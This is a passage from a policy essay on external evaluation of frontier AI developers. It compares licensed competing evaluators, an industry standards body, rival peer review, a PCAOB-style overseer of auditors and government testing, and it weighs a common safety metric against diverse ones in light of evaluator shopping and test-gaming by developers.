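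*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. The evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then say publicly which recommendations it planned to follow, and serious problems it left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body. The commitments by Amodei and Altman don't guarantee any of these measures.

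Even if their findings stay private, embedded evaluators will probably still lead to specific fixes, because a developer benefits from learning of a weakness before an attacker does. Publication matters more for problems that are expensive to fix or that mainly endanger people outside the company. It also lets other evaluators check whether a fix works on tests the developer hasn't seen.

### Competing designs

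Supporters of IVOs want many licensed evaluators to compete. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, praises the July version of the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard (adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk) and leaving the testing methods to the evaluators. The government could revoke an evaluator's licence if its work failed in practice. In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and make them permanent.

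Competition could improve testing methods, but the market would be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If each needed two assessments a year, there would be only ten a year to compete for. If five IVOs each served one developer, an IVO that lost its client would lose all its frontier assessment work. Large underwriters each had similar power over the rating agencies because there were so few of them.

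Revoking licences might not discipline evaluators much either. The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Such disasters may be too rare to show which evaluators were lenient. Unless the government also judged evaluators by near misses and repeat tests, this design would most likely encourage developers to shop for lenient evaluators and do only the minimum needed to comply. Forum-shopping theory offers some reassurance only when people relying on a verdict can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, which is hard when both are licensed.

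Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead discussed a single industry standards body, which would fit the White House's preference for self-regulation. One official told Curi that the top companies needed to reach consensus because they "haven't agreed on anything". Companies know their own systems best, and through a common body they could share information about new attacks. Developers would also have no rival evaluator to turn to.

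But the members would probably agree on a standard that all of them could already meet or nearly meet. That would likely raise the weakest member's safeguards but give the others little reason to do more. The members would also know the tests well because they helped write them. If developers trained models specifically to pass the body's tests, outsiders would need a separate evaluator to notice.

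Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. Rivals have a strong motive to find faults, so they are less likely to cater to the developer, but they might exaggerate the faults or agree to go easy on each other. Some people doubt that companies competing so fiercely would cooperate at all.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the firms auditing America's listed companies. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, and work under standard terms meant to stop developers from shopping around for auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on making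 auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

How well this works would depend on what the oversight body checks. In Gujarat, pollution audits were truthful after auditors were randomly assigned, paid centrally and subject to repeat measurements. An overseer that only read auditors' paperwork would have none of these safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. If the overseer could repeat a sample of audits and see every preliminary finding, both shopping and catering would be much riskier. That would make robust improvement more likely than under competition alone, at least for the properties the auditors measure.

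Under government testing, the state rather than the developer picks the evaluator, pays it and sets the metric. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with so few frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private evaluation industry. It also warns that a requirement to test before release would only be as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with every new model.

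A well-funded government evaluator would leave developers little room to shop among evaluators. If it kept part of its testing private, developers would also have reason to work on everything they thought it might examine. But it would have its own blind spots. A government that wanted domestic companies to release models quickly could also pressure it, and private testing would make that pressure harder to see.

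### Common or diverse metrics

If every evaluator used the same metric, a developer couldn't improve its result by changing evaluators unless an evaluator cheated. Buyers could compare companies directly. A second team could also repeat a test and expect roughly the same answer, which would make a dishonest evaluator easier to catch. Today, a developer that receives two conflicting reports may reasonably distrust both, or choose the one it likes.

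A common metric would also mean less work for the developer's staff, who wouldn't have to support several versions of nearly the same test. SB 813 already leans toward a common metric by directing the agency to promote comparability and reduce duplicated work where practicable.

One argument for diverse metrics is that little is known about how to measure AI safety. If every evaluator adopts the same flawed test, no other result will reveal the flaw, and developers will have a strong incentive to train their models to do well on that test. A test written into law would also be slow to change. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating approaches the company chose, and should protect those criteria against gaming.

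A common metric would also have to be based on one view where experts disagree about values, as the psychiatrists did when they rated chatbot answers. Developers would then build products to suit that view.

Few people in this debate want complete uniformity or complete freedom. Fathom would fix the standard and let the methods vary. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the audit process and the structure of the report but let auditors choose their methods. Under either proposal, developers could still shop for a favourable evaluator if the standard is loose. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a developer has "adequately" mitigated a risk, and the developer would prefer to hire the one that thinks it has.

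Some apparent disagreement might disappear if evaluators stated their verdicts more narrowly. Kalkar and colleagues want each verdict to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator assessed. A model might be fine for drafting emails but unsuitable for screening job applicants, so an evaluator who approved the first use wouldn't contradict one who rejected the second. The rule would also prevent a developer from using a favourable result on one product to vouch for its whole company.

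Rules meant to save effort could reduce useful diversity among evaluators. Under SB 813, the agency must accept reports prepared for other, similar requirements where practicable. Under SB 315, a developer can comply through a federal regime if that regime's audit rules are at least as strict. If several governments accept the same report, the developer will only have to satisfy one evaluator. That is efficient if the evaluator is good, but if it isn't, nobody else will be in a position to notice.

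As a compromise, all evaluators could run a small common test alongside their own private tests and publish both sets of results. The common test would show whether evaluators were applying the same standard. Developers would probably still prepare hardest for it, but readers could check whether gains on the common test carried over to the private ones.
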